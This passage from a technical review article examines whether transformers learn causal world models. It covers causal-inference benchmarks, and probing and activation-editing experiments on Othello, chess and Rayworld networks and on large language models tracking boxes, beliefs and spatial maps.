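Observations alone can't reveal the direction when there is a hidden cause, so the first row doesn't show a failure of reasoning. The second row is more informative. When Xun deleted the observations from the records, the network trained on mixed records also got the direction mostly right, so it could use interventions, but the observations interfered. Doubling the interventions while keeping the observations did not help. If large language models behave similarly, a prompt full of correlations could lead a model to the wrong answer even when the prompt also describes the decisive experiment. A version with 0.93 billion parameters still gave the wrong direction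 more often with mixed records (32 percent) than with interventions alone (6 percent), but with interventions alone it also predicted almost no effect in most worlds.

### Writing down the whole mechanism

*ReplaySCM* (Batzoglou, 2026) tests whether language models can write a complete structural causal model. Each of the 1,300 problems contains tables of true/false values from a small invented system, recorded under several interventions. The language model must write a rule for every variable that has causes, and a program then runs the rules under the interventions in the tables and under new ones.

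Suppose a system has a variable R with no causes and a variable Y whose rule is "not R". One row shows R = 0 and Y = 1, and another shows that setting R to 1 gives Y = 0. The answer "Y = not R" reproduces both rows, while "Y = R" reproduces neither. A differently worded rule that always gives the same values is also correct. Having to give a rule that reproduces the rows makes it much harder to score well through the kind of shortcut found in yes-or-no benchmarks.

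The table shows results for problems in which the prompt gave the order of the variables, from causes to effects, and for problems in which it did not. A problem counts as solved if the answer reproduces every row in the prompt and every row under new interventions.

| | Solved, order given | Solved, order hidden |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 34.4% | 29.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 29.2% | 16.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26.0% | 12.0% |
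| Symbolic search | 59.6% | 53.6% |

The symbolic search is an ordinary program that looks for rules fitting all the rows in the prompt. When it knows the order, it almost always finds such rules, but they often fail under new interventions because a finite table can fit more than one SCM. So a score of 60 percent is close to what fitting the data alone can achieve. GPT-5.4 fitted all the rows in 61 percent of problems with a known order, and 56 percent of those answers also passed the new interventions, compared with 61 percent of the search's. GPT-5.4's main difficulty was finding rules that fit, since those it found generalised almost as often as the search's.

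When the order was hidden, GPT-5.4 identified most of the direct causes, with an F1 score of 0.89, but got every cause in the system right in only 28 percent of problems. A graph with a few wrong arrows may give correct answers to most questions but a wrong answer to an important one. The models had no tools and only one attempt, so the results are weak evidence of how well a model would do if it could write and run its own search program. Like CLadder, the benchmark tests causal inference rather than causal knowledge.

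### Learning which tokens depend on which

A more basic question is whether transformers can learn the statistical patterns from which causal structure can be inferred. In *Models with a Cause*, Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2026) trained transformers on sequences from mixtures of Markov chains. Once the chain is known, the probability of the next token depends only on the current one. Two sequences from such a mixture are equally probable if they start with the same token and contain the same steps in a different order. For example, A-A-B-A and A-B-A-A both start with A and contain the steps A to A, A to B and B to A.

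The transformers learned both properties in that they ranked probabilities correctly, though they didn't match the exact values. A correct ranking may be enough to tell whether one token depends on another, but not how strongly. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin also proved that, under standard assumptions, existing algorithms can recover a unique causal model from such sequences, because earlier tokens can cause later ones but not the reverse. The proof covers causal relations among tokens, which can differ from those among the events the text describes. In "the street is wet because it rained", the effect comes first, so a model that learned the causal structure of the text would still have to work out the causal structure of the weather.

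### Predicting what an action does

Text adventures and similar environments come closer to ordinary language while keeping known rules. An agent types an action, such as opening a drawer, and the environment returns a description of what happens. In *From Word to World*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) had language models simulate the environment by predicting the description that follows each action. Because the agent chooses the actions, each prediction is about the effect of an intervention.

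The table shows how often the prediction matched the real description exactly. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had three examples in their prompts, and Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, was fine-tuned on tens of thousands of recorded sessions for each environment.

| | Household tasks | Science tasks | Text adventure | Online shop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 67.1% | 49.4% | 44.3% | 65.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77.0% | 73.1% | 49.1% | 56.7% |
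| Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned | 99.9% | 98.6% | 70.6% | 79.1% |

Exact matching underestimates what the prompted models know, because a correct prediction in different words counts as wrong. Without examples, GPT-5 scored 35 percent on the household tasks, less than the much weaker GPT-4o-mini. Three examples are unlikely to have taught it how drawers work, so they probably helped by showing it the wording of the environment's replies.

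A more demanding test is whether errors build up. Li and colleagues let agents carry out whole tasks inside the fine-tuned Qwen model, then replayed the same actions in the real environment. In the household environment, the replayed actions succeeded 96 percent as often as agents working directly in the real environment. The figure was 91 percent for science tasks, 92 percent for the text adventure and 67 percent for the online shop, where a model can't predict what a search will return. In the 2026 conference version, Li and colleagues also report that checking actions in the model before carrying them out improved GPT-4o's results in the shop by 5.5 percent.

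These results, the best in this group of experiments, concern the third condition for a usable causal variable, correct predictions under interventions. But the fine-tuned model had seen many sessions from the same environments, and its usefulness depended on how widely the recorded behaviour varied, as with the taxi routes and Othello games. Li and colleagues started from pretrained models, so comparing them with a network trained from scratch on the same sessions would show how much of the accuracy came from pretraining.

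## Reading and editing the state inside small models of known worlds

Small worlds with known rules also let researchers look inside a network for variables that represent the objects being acted on, and calculate what should follow if they change one. *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking* (2021) proposed using chess transcripts because the true state of the board is always known, and used prompts to test how well a network tracked it. Later work looked inside the network, mostly using the simpler game of Othello.

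Othello players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8×8 board that starts with four discs in the centre. Each new disc must trap one or more of the opponent's discs in a straight line between itself and another disc of the player's colour, and the trapped discs then change colour. The list of moves therefore determines the board, but working out a disc's colour means tracking every time it flipped.

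### A network that learned Othello from lists of moves

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move in games of Othello. Its 60 tokens stood for the squares where a player can place a disc, and nothing in the data indicated that there was a board or how the squares were arranged. One version learned from 20 million games of random legal moves and another from about 140,000 championship games. The move ranked most probable was illegal 0.01 percent of the time for the version trained on random games, 5.17 percent for the one trained on championship games, and 93 percent for an untrained network. Memorised games can't explain the low error rate, because a network trained without any game that opened with C5, a quarter of all possible games, still made illegal choices only 0.02 percent of the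 time.

Linear probes trained to classify each square as black, white or empty got at least 20 percent of squares wrong on the trained network, not much better than the roughly 27 percent on an untrained one. Non-linear probes got as few as 1.7 percent wrong on the trained network but about 25 percent on the untrained one, so their low error rate was not due to the probes alone.

To test whether the network used this board, Li and colleagues changed the activations until the probe reported a different colour for one square. They repeated the step

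x′ = x − α ∂L(p(x), B′)/∂x,

where x is the vector of activations, p the probe, B′ the board they wanted and L the probe's error measured against that board. Editing one layer was not enough, because later layers gather information from the earlier moves again. In one example, the network changed the disc back a layer later. The researchers therefore edited every layer from the fourth onwards.

They made 2,000 such edits, half of them to boards that legal play can reach and half to boards that it can't. They counted how many legal moves the network missed and how many illegal ones it proposed on the edited board. The average number of errors fell from 2.68 without editing to 0.12 with it for the reachable boards, and from 2.59 to 0.06 for the unreachable ones. The unreachable boards are the better evidence, because the network can't have learned the right moves for them from any game.

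### Why "mine" and "yours" are easier to read than "black" and "white"

Li and colleagues concluded that the network stored the board in a non-linear form. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that a linear probe works if it classifies each disc as belonging to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"), instead of as black or white. Their probe classified up to 99.6 percent of squares correctly, while the best linear probe for black and white reached 75 percent.

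A linear probe for black discs fails even if the network perfectly stores whether each disc is "mine" or "yours" and whose turn it is. Let m be +1 if a disc is "mine" and −1 if it is "yours", and let t be +1 when black is about to move and −1 when white is. The disc is black when m × t = +1, and no weighted sum of m and t has the right sign in all four cases. A non-linear probe can compute their product. Storing discs as "mine" and "yours" also makes sense, since the same rule for legal moves then works for both players.

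*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compared these probes with how well one can predict the board without calculating any flips. The linear probe for black and white did worse than that baseline. The probe for "mine" and "yours" closed 92 percent of the gap between the baseline and a perfect score, so it was reading the results of the flips.

A failed probe may therefore mean only that the researchers chose the wrong variables. Nanda and colleagues give the example of a network that calculates gravity. It might store the square of a distance, and someone probing for the distance itself would call the representation non-linear. Researchers can make this mistake even with a board of 64 squares, and they can easily make it with something as complex as a street.

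### One edit, step by step

Suppose black opens with C5. This traps the white disc on D5, which turns black, and leaves white with only the disc on E4. White can now play C4, C6 or E6, each of which traps one black disc between the new disc and the one on E4.

The edit is to turn D5 white again inside the network. White is about to move, so D5 has to change from "yours" to "mine". The linear probe has a vector p of 512 numbers for "D5 is mine", and the method of Nanda and colleagues adds a multiple of it to the activations at every layer:

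x′ = x + αp.

The list of moves stays the same. The correct predictions for white change as follows.

| | White discs | Black discs | Legal moves for white |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual board | E4 | C5, D4, D5, E5 | C4, C6, E6 |
| Edited board | D5, E4 | C5, D4, E5 | B5, C4, D3, E6, F5 |

C6 is no longer legal because it depended on trapping D5. B5, D3 and F5 become legal because each traps a black disc against the new white one. No game can reach this board, since black's first move always leaves white with one disc. Learning only which replies usually follow C5 would not lead a network to predict the three new moves.

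Across 1,000 edits of this kind, made later in the game, the average number of errors fell from 2.72 to 0.10. Nanda and colleagues also erased discs by adding the vector for "empty", which reduced the average from 2.73 to 0.02. So a single direction in the activations works both for reading a square and for changing it.

The usual account of OthelloGPT, in which the network first updates its board and then works out the legal moves, is incomplete (summarised in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, 2025). Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of the game, the network sometimes had the right legal moves at an earlier layer than the right board, and this became more common towards the end. Most empty squares are legal by then, so a cruder rule may be enough. Edits to the board still worked late in the game, cutting errors from 1.99 to 0.11, so the network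 seems to use the board alongside cruder rules.

Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026), in *MetaOthello*, trained each network on two games with different rules. A probe trained on one game could edit the network's representation of the board in the other almost as well as a probe trained on that other game. Many openings are legal in both games but lead to different boards, and they found a component in the middle layers that determined which rules the network applied. Steering this component switched the rules. The network therefore kept the state of the board somewhat separate from the rules for changing it, as an SCM separates variables from functions.

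The evidence that these models represent the rules is weaker. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, found that linear probes on Othello-GPT can distinguish legal moves from illegal ones. The probes can also tell apart three kinds of illegal move: those onto an occupied square, those that trap nothing, and those that would be legal for the other player. But the network learned to predict legality, so finding legality represented inside it is less surprising than finding a board. Cao and colleagues did not test whether editing the directions found by the probes makes the network break a particular rule.

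### When a readable board has no effect

*Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), a study of robot-control networks, calls a variable weakly decodable if a probe can read it on new examples similar to those the probe was trained on. It calls the variable strongly decodable if the same probe still works after someone alters the input so that the variable changes. Even strong decodability does not guarantee that edits to the network's internal state will work.

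In *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023) edited the board state inside an Othello model one layer at a time. Edits worked best in the middle layers and early in the game. In the last two layers, a linear probe read 99.5 percent of squares correctly, but edits had no effect on the next move. Probably the network has finished using the board state by then, and the probe is reading a leftover copy.

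Hazineh and colleagues also trained a network with a single layer. It chose legal moves about 95 percent of the time, and a linear probe could read the board state from its activations, but editing that state did not change its moves accordingly. A network with four layers and one attention head per layer behaved much like the full network. Probing alone would have suggested that both networks had the same world model.

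Chess is a harder test than Othello because it has more kinds of piece and the training games were played by people trying to win. Earlier attempts to edit the Othello network trained on human games had worked poorly. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, suspected that that network had been trained on too few games, and trained chess networks on 16 million Lichess games, written out character by character. Linear probes on the larger network identified the contents of 99.6 percent of squares, compared with 74.7 percent on an untrained network. This figure makes the network look slightly more accurate than it is, because small errors add up over 64 squares, as a reader of Karvonen's earlier results pointed out in the comment *99.2% square accuracy is consistent with 50% position accuracy*. Even at 99.6 percent, there is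 on average about one wrong square in every four positions.

Karvonen edited the network's internal state to delete the piece it was about to move. The edit raised the share of the network's moves that were legal on the board without that piece from 40.5 percent to 92 percent. In one case, however, deleting a pawn also made the other pawns harder for the probe to detect, which counts against the fourth condition for a usable causal variable, that researchers can change it without changing others.

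The chess network also estimated the players' skill, which is not given in the transcript. Probes distinguished players rated below 1550 from those rated above 2050 with 90.5 percent accuracy, compared with 69.3 percent on an untrained network. Adding a vector for high skill raised the network's win rate against a weak chess program from 16.7 to 43.2 percent in games that began with 20 random moves. Skill is a hidden cause of the moves, so learning to predict moves can lead a network to infer a cause from its effects and store it.

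### Simpler rules and harder edits

Brodjian, Hobley and Perona (2026), in *When Generative Models Act as Simulators*, investigated what makes a variable editable. They trained transformers of the same size on different worlds, so that differences in the results would come from the worlds. They edited each network in two ways. The first was steering, which uses a probe to decide how to change the activations z so that they match a desired state s*. One version uses a linear probe, which reads the state as Wz + b:

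z* = z + αW⁺(s* − (Wz + b)).

The bracket is the difference between the desired state and the probe's reading. W⁺, the pseudoinverse of W, converts it into the smallest change in the activations that would correct the reading when α is 1. The other version uses a non-linear probe f and takes 100 small steps, much as Li and colleagues did:

z ← z − η∇L(f(z), s*).

The second way was an inverse map. Brodjian and colleagues trained a small network g to predict the activations from the true state, then replaced the activations at one layer with its output:

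z* = g(s*).

Nobody trained the probes or the inverse map on the outputs that a successful edit should produce. To score an edit, the researchers looked only at the parts of the output that should change. If d₁ is the prediction's distance from the correct output for the edited world and d₀ its distance from the correct output for the original world, the edit index is

(d₀ − d₁)/(d₀ + d₁).

The index is +1 for a perfect edit and −1 if the network still predicts the original world exactly. Brodjian and colleagues counted an edit as successful if the index was at least +0.4 and the error over the whole output fell by at least a quarter.

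The comparison covers standard Othello and three variants. In the first variant, a player may place a disc next to any disc of the same colour. The second uses the first variant's placement rule but has no flipping. The third uses the standard placement rule, also without flipping. In the first two columns, a linear probe scores 1 if it reads the board perfectly and 0 if it does no better than guessing each square's most common state. The other columns give the edit index.

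| Rules | Board read from moves | Board read from activations | Steering, linear probe | Steering, non-linear probe | Inverse map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.79 | 0.98 | +0.82 | +0.83 | +0.81 |
| Adjacent placement, flips | 0.89 | 0.95 | +0.35 | −0.06 | +0.66 |
| Adjacent placement, no flips | 0.99 | 0.99 | −0.23 | −0.96 | −0.03 |
| Standard placement, no flips | 1.00 | 1.00 | −0.95 | −0.97 | −0.93 |

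Probes read the board best in the two games where edits failed. When discs never flip, each disc keeps the colour of the player who placed it, so a linear probe can read the board directly from the list of moves. The probe's success on the activations is therefore no evidence that the network computed anything.

In the last game, every match fills the same checkerboard pattern in a different order. A disc on a given square always has the same colour, so the network only needs to track which squares are full. An edit that changes the colour creates a situation that the training data don't cover, so it is hard to count the network's lack of response against it.

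In the third game, the legal moves still depend on the colours, and the network predicts those moves almost perfectly, so it must use the colours in some form. No single inverse map for the whole game could find them, but a map fitted only to the situation after move 20 succeeded, with an index of +0.86. That map also worked at nearby moves when the same player was about to move, but failed whenever it was the other player's turn. The network apparently represents the colours differently depending on whose turn it is.

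### Discs in Rayworld

Rayworld, the other world that Brodjian and colleagues built, is closer to video. Two discs move in straight lines across a flat area, and an observer sees them as a single row of 128 pixels, one for each ray of sight. Nearer discs cover more pixels, and one disc can hide the other. The true state is eight numbers that give the positions and velocities of both discs. An edit moves one disc to a new place.

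Probes could read this state well. A non-linear probe reached an R² of 0.97, but it also reached 0.95 on an untrained network, so most of that success came from information already in the frames. Steering failed, with indices of −0.10 and −0.16. With α set to 1, the edited activations gave exactly the desired reading on the linear probe, but the predicted frame hardly changed. The probe's direction varies with the disc's position, but the network does not use it to draw the disc.

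The inverse map worked, with an index of +0.59, so some activations make the network draw the disc in its new place, even though the probes couldn't find them. This doesn't show that the network stores positions, because the inverse map was probably writing a half-finished picture into the activations. When Brodjian and colleagues passed each layer's activations directly to the output, a rough version of the next frame appeared after the third layer and most of the finished frame after the fifth. The inverse map worked at about the same depths. A separate small network trained to draw frames from the true state scored +0.61 by itself, slightly more than the inverse map.

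A comparison of steering results also suggests that the network works with pictures. In a version with only five rays, steering reached +0.51 and +0.60 when the probes read which pixels a disc covers, but only +0.14 and −0.10 when they read its position.

Even successful edits did not last. In one set of cases, the index was +0.61 for the next frame but −0.63 one frame later, because the transformer rereads the original frames at every step, and they show the disc on its old path. Brodjian and colleagues made an edit persist by also rewriting the earlier frames to match. In an SCM, by contrast, an intervention carries through to everything that depends on the changed variable. The Othello experiments by Li, Nanda and their colleagues tested only the next move, so they don't show whether the edits would last through a game.

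### The least that a predictor has to remember

Brodjian and colleagues explain these differences with an idea from computational mechanics, a theory of how much of the past a predictor needs. Take two histories x and x′, and let u be any future inputs that come from outside, such as the direction in which someone points the camera. The histories belong to the same "causal state" if

P(future | x, u) = P(future | x′, u) for every u.

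A predictor can discard every difference between two such histories without making worse predictions. Despite its name, a causal state is defined by what it predicts, and it does not necessarily distinguish causes from their correlates.

In standard Othello, the move history affects which moves are legal only through the current board, and there may be few simpler summaries that predict as well. On the checkerboard, colour doesn't improve predictions once you know which squares are full, so the minimal summary leaves it out. In Rayworld, Brodjian and colleagues suspect that the network shifts the last few frames along and cleans up the result, without working out the discs' two-dimensional positions.

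The theory fits the checkerboard better than it fits the game with adjacent placement and no flips. In that game, the minimal summary must include the colours, yet most edits failed. A causal state specifies what information a network must keep but not how the network encodes it, and an edit's success depends on the encoding.

The theory does suggest how to make a network more editable, because a predictor has to remember more distinctions when more external inputs are possible. Brodjian and colleagues therefore changed the viewpoint from frame to frame and hid the next viewpoint until the network had processed the current frame. In one version, the network then had to draw the next frame using only the activations it had already computed for the current one. In another, it could look back at the whole history once it knew the viewpoint. The table gives the edit index for positions with eight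 rays.

| Training | Steering, linear probe | Steering, non-linear probe |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed viewpoint | +0.21 | −0.07 |
| Hidden viewpoint, current activations only | +0.55 | +0.42 |
| Hidden viewpoint, whole history | −0.79 | −0.61 |

The probes could steer the network when it had to prepare for any viewpoint. The gain was smaller with 128 rays, where the indices reached only +0.20 and +0.14. Showing the network five fixed viewpoints at once made positions easier to read but no easier to edit, so steering seems to depend on the network having to prepare for a view it hasn't yet been given.

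An external input resembles the x in do(X = x), because nothing inside the world determines it. Brodjian and colleagues suggest that training a network to predict the results of many possible actions would put the same pressure on it, but did not test this. They used only one type of network with eight layers, so some of the differences between worlds may depend on that choice.

### A causal graph from attention

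The experiments above look for the state of a world. In *A Causal World Model Underlying Next Token Prediction*, Rohekar, Gurwicz and colleagues (2025) instead look for a causal graph in attention, the mechanism by which a transformer passes information between tokens. Each attention head computes a matrix A, whose entry in row i and column j is the weight that token i gives to token j.

They compare this matrix with an SCM in which every variable is a weighted sum of its direct causes plus noise, X = GX + U. Solving for X gives X = (I − G)⁻¹U, and each entry of (I − G)⁻¹ adds up the influence of one variable on another along all paths. Rohekar and colleagues divide each row of A by its diagonal entry, which they write as D⁻¹A, and assume that

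D⁻¹A = (I − G)⁻¹.

They use this to calculate how the tokens should correlate, test which tokens are independent once others are held fixed, and draw a separate graph for each last-layer head in each game.

In the Othello example, black's first move turns a disc black, and black's second move uses that disc to trap another, so that move depends on the first. White's first move doesn't depend on black's first, and white's second depends on both opening moves. The graph derived from the attention matrix has arrows for exactly these dependencies.

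To test the method more widely, Rohekar and colleagues gave games of random legal moves to Othello and chess networks trained on human games. They scored how clearly each attention matrix separated dependent from independent tokens. The networks were more likely to choose a legal move when this score was high. Disabling high-scoring heads also did more damage than disabling low-scoring ones, which is better evidence that the high-scoring heads do something useful. In Othello, however, the difference in scores between legal and illegal moves was statistically significant only after 15 to 22 moves.

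The main weakness is inferring causes from attention. By the last layer, the vector at a token's position contains information from many earlier tokens, so a large attention weight on the third move need not mean that the third move itself mattered. The last layer's attention may also contribute little. When Brodjian and colleagues stopped their standard Othello network from attending to other positions in its last two layers, its prediction error rose by only 0.013 nats per move, from 2.03. A graph built from that network's last-layer attention would describe something that adds little to its accuracy. Rohekar and colleagues' network was trained on championship games and may work differently. They acknowledge that attention supports only associations and that the graph's arrows depend on further assumptions.

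Even a correct graph over tokens is not a graph of the world. Othello is an unusually favourable case, because each token stands for one event and the tokens come in the order of the events, but the graph still has no nodes for the discs. It can show that black's first move made the second possible, but not that it did so by changing the colour of a particular disc. Nobody could use it to work out the effect of the edit to D5 above, which changed a disc's colour without any move.

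The gap is wider in ordinary text, where a report may describe the same event three times and some words depend on each other only because of grammar. Changing a token also differs from changing an event. If someone changes "dry" to "rainy" in a weather report, a reader should expect more umbrellas and a wetter street, just as they would after learning that it rained. If someone instead changes the report to mention more umbrellas, the reader should still expect a wetter street, even though handing out umbrellas doesn't make the street wet. A graph of how words affect later words would therefore have arrows to the wet street from both the rain and the umbrellas.

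### From a board to an open world

*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) discusses a demanding standard for calling an internal feature a representation. The feature must causally affect the network's behaviour, and the network must use it in a way that explains the network's success. Othello-GPT's internal representation of the board meets this standard. Training a network to predict the next token can therefore produce variables that the network stores and uses. Researchers can change these variables one at a time, even to create combinations that never occur in the data.

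Othello makes it easier to read and edit a network's internal state. The moves completely determine the board, so nothing is hidden or uncertain. The best-studied networks were trained on random games, and networks trained this way passed coherence tests that networks trained on championship games failed. Researchers also know which 64 variables to look for and what should happen after every edit.

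Text about a street leaves out most of what is there, and some of the text is wrong, so a network can at best store probabilities, such as a 70 percent chance of rain. A probe trained on the actual weather would then make errors even if the network had inferred everything it could from the text. An edit is also harder to judge, because no rules determine which continuations are correct for a street where it has stopped raining. The chess network's estimate of skill is encouraging, because it represents something uncertain and can be edited. But hidden information does not always lead to an editable variable. In a version of Rayworld, the network had to keep track of discs that disappeared for up to 12 frames, and steering towards their positions still failed.

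The experiment with hidden viewpoints suggests two opposite expectations for language models. A story's next sentence could be about the weather, the pavement or the people, so a model might benefit from keeping a general description of the scene. But a standard transformer can look back at the whole text once the next sentence's topic is clear, and in Rayworld the gain disappeared under that condition. A large language model could answer questions about rain and wet streets correctly by computing each answer when it is needed, without keeping a single variable for rain that an edit could change.

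## What has been found inside large language models

Researchers have used the same methods on language models trained on ordinary text, mostly with short stories they write themselves so that they know every fact in the story. They can then test whether a model keeps an updated description of the scene, as Othello-GPT does of the board, or works out each fact only when the text requires it.

### Boxes whose contents change

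In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) described the contents of seven boxes to a model and then listed changes, such as putting a watch into Box 1 or moving the apple from Box 0 to Box 1. The prompt ended with "Box 1 contains the", which the model had to complete.

They trained two sets of linear probes on the activations of CodeLlama-13B at that last word. One set predicted which box each object was in. For objects mentioned in the text, its accuracy was less than 30 percent, compared with about 12 percent for guessing. The other set predicted only whether an object was in Box 1, and its accuracy was nearly 90 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. So the activations contained information about the box being asked about and little about the others. Probes on the sentences describing the changes didn't find up-to-date contents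 either. The model seems to look up all the relevant sentences at once when it reaches the question, rather than applying the changes one after another from layer to layer.

This differs from Othello-GPT, possibly because of the task. A disc in Othello can change colour several times without any move naming its square, while the box stories name every object that moves. Tang and colleagues suspect that these explicit mentions make a running record unnecessary. An instruction like "swap the contents of Boxes 1 and 2" would be a harder test because it doesn't name the objects that move.

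When an object is removed, the model tags it, which makes it a less likely answer whichever box the prompt asks about. Tang and colleagues used this to predict where the model would make mistakes, found those mistakes in its answers, and corrected some of them by cancelling the tag. The model therefore uses the tag, but the tag works roughly like an instruction not to mention the object, rather than a record of where the object is.

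### Copying activations between two sentences

Activation patching can reveal what a particular activation contributes to the output. Take two sentences of a kind used by Bhattacharyya and Wein (2026), in *For What Reason?*:

- John studied hard, so he was ___ to pass the exam.
- John studied hard, yet he was ___ to pass the exam.

A model filling the gap with "able" or "unable" should choose "able" in the first sentence and "unable" in the second. The experimenter saves the activation at one layer and one position from the run on the "yet" sentence and copies it into the run on the "so" sentence.

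Let D be the model's score for "able" minus its score for "unable", before the model converts scores to probabilities. The effect of the patch is

(D_patched − D_so) / (D_yet − D_so).

The effect is 0 if the patch leaves D unchanged and 1 if it moves D to its value for the "yet" sentence. If D is 3 for "so", −2 for "yet" and −1 after the patch, the effect is 0.8.

The meaning of a successful patch depends on where it is made. Patching the connective in the first layer is almost the same as typing the other word, so success shows only that the word matters. Patching the last position in the last layer copies a finished answer. Patches in between are more informative, especially if they produce an answer that neither sentence would give by itself.

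### What Carla believes is in the cup

Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, obtained such an answer from Llama-3-70B. In a typical story, Bob fills a bottle with beer, then Carla fills a cup with coffee, and the question is what Carla believes the cup contains. A second story reverses the order of the characters and changes the drinks, so the right answer is tea, now the first drink mentioned.

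The researchers copied the activation at the last position from the second story into the first. When they copied it after layer 56, the model answered "tea", because the activation already contained the finished answer. When they copied it between layers 34 and 52, the model answered "beer". Beer is not the correct answer to either story, so the activation must have carried something like "the drink mentioned first", which the model then looked up in the story it was reading. The effect was consistent across 80 pairs of stories.

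Prakash and colleagues call this a lookback. While reading, the model stores labels alongside the word "coffee" that identify the character and the object associated with it. When the model processes the question, it produces matching labels, and attention uses the match to find the drink. Like the box results, this suggests that the model stores facts where they appear in the text and retrieves them when needed. It also shows that the model uses the labels, which a probe result does not show.

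By default, neither character sees what the other does, so the model should answer "unknown" when asked what Carla believes is in Bob's bottle. Some stories state that one character can observe the other. Copying the activations for that statement into a story where the character could not observe the other changed the model's answer from "unknown" to the name of the drink. The model therefore stores who can see whom and uses this information to determine whether one character's action affects another's belief.

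Later work questions whether the model has a variable specifically for beliefs. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026) finds that the model stores the real contents and the believed contents in the same place, and a separate component selects between them. *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms* (2026) compares beliefs with other things that can be out of date, such as photographs and values stored by a program. Vectors derived from these other cases changed the model's answers about beliefs 75 to 111 percent as much as a vector derived from beliefs did. The variable seems to represent any difference from how things are, including a false belief. Edits tested only on belief stories could not have revealed this, because they would have worked under either interpretation.

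### Above, below and behind

Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, looked for representations of spatial position in Llama-3.2-3B. They gave the model sentences such as "The cup is above the table", using 61 objects and six directions. Linear probes on the model's activations identified the directions almost perfectly. This is weak evidence of a spatial model, because each sentence names the direction and a probe on the raw text could succeed too.

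If the model stores space as a map, the vector for "above and right" should be close to the sum of the vectors for "above" and "right". In the full activations, the angle between that vector and the sum was 67 degrees, where 0 is a perfect match and 90 means no relation. The angle fell to 7 degrees when the researchers kept only a few dimensions that capture the differences between directions. The model may contain a small map, but most of the differences between these vectors lie outside it.

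To test whether the model uses the map, Tehenan and colleagues asked it where the object was and added the vector for a direction to its activations just before it answered. The table shows how often the model named that direction.

| Direction added | Success in 100 attempts |
|---|---|
| Above | 100 |
| Below | 100 |
| Left | 100 |
| Right | 79 |
| In front | 62 |
| Behind | 5 |

The edits clearly affect the output, but they may only make a word more likely. A vector that promotes the word "above" would score 100 whether or not it changed the model's representation of where the cup is. One could test for this by telling the model that a book lies to the left of the cup, moving the cup with an edit, and asking where the book is relative to the table. The study covers only static scenes, so it doesn't test whether the model could predict where a falling cup would go.

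### Maps inferred from a prompt

A model can also infer a map that no text describes. In *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026), Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues assigned fruits to the points of a grid and gave models a list of the fruits visited on a random walk between neighbouring points. The models then saw a few examples of moving two steps to the right, such as from lime to fig, and had to do the same from another fruit. Lepori and colleagues had earlier found that models fail at this task.

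Matsutani and colleagues added up to 32 complete demonstrations, each with its own walk, examples and answer. The fruits were in different places each time, so the models could not copy the answers. Accuracy improved in all nine models tested. Yet in the three Qwen3 models examined most closely, probes identified which fruits were neighbours equally well with and without demonstrations, so the models had stored the map even without them.

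The researchers then erased the map from the activations and compared the damage with that from erasing random directions. The extra damage from erasing the map was greater when the prompt contained demonstrations, so the demonstrations had made the models rely on the map more. The demonstrations had also changed where the map was in the activations, since a probe trained on prompts with demonstrations could not read the map from prompts without them. An edit that fails with one prompt might therefore work with another. Matsutani and colleagues describe the models' use of the map as partial, and note that demonstrations also help in other ways, such as by letting a model rule out some candidates.

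*Belief or Circuitry?* (Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues, 2026) used similar walks to test whether Llama-3.1-8B infers a whole map or just copies steps it has seen. The walks followed either a grid or a ring of 16 words. Adding a vector for "grid rather than ring" recovered 45 percent of the difference between the model's predictions for the two maps, while random vectors had almost no effect. So the model uses some information about which map applies.

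The patching result from Kowalyshyn and colleagues is less convincing. They copied late-layer activations from a grid prompt into a ring prompt, and the model then predicted grid steps that the ring prompt had never shown. But the grid prompt had shown such steps, and its late-layer activations may already contain the prediction. The researchers themselves conclude that the model probably combines inferred structure with copying. In either case, the lines on these maps connect neighbours, not causes and effects.

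### Readable early, rarely editable

The gap between storing and using information also appears during training. In *Lagged Coupling*, Xun (2026) studied six Pythia models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters. Xun tested eight published versions of each model, from training step 1,000 to step 143,000, on four kinds of simple task with known right answers.

A linear probe could read the relevant variable almost perfectly at step 1,000 in every model. The models' own answers improved much more slowly. In the largest model, the chance that a correct case received a higher answer score than an incorrect one rose from 52 percent, close to guessing, and reached 91 percent only at the end of training. Adding the probe's direction to the activations had no clear effect in 43 of the 48 combinations of model and training step. It made the answers worse in four, all within the first 2,000 steps,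 and better in one.

Xun describes this as representations becoming readable before they affect the output. The answers lag behind the probes, but most of the edits never started to work. With 48 comparisons, about two would pass the study's threshold by chance, so the single improvement could easily be due to chance. The early edits may also have failed because they were too large. In the largest model at step 1,000, the activations typically measured only 0.038 along the probe's direction, so an edit of length 1 was about 26 times the typical value. By the end of training the typical value was 2.16, so the same edit was less than half of it.

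A model has learned very little by step 1,000, so a nearly perfect probe at that stage may be detecting only the wording of the prompt. Testing an untrained network would help settle this, as it did for Rayworld. The edits changed only one direction at one layer, and a replication on two OLMo-2 models gave weaker results. Xun's findings show that even a nearly perfect probe may identify a direction that is useless for editing, but given these limits, they do not show that the models ignore the variables.

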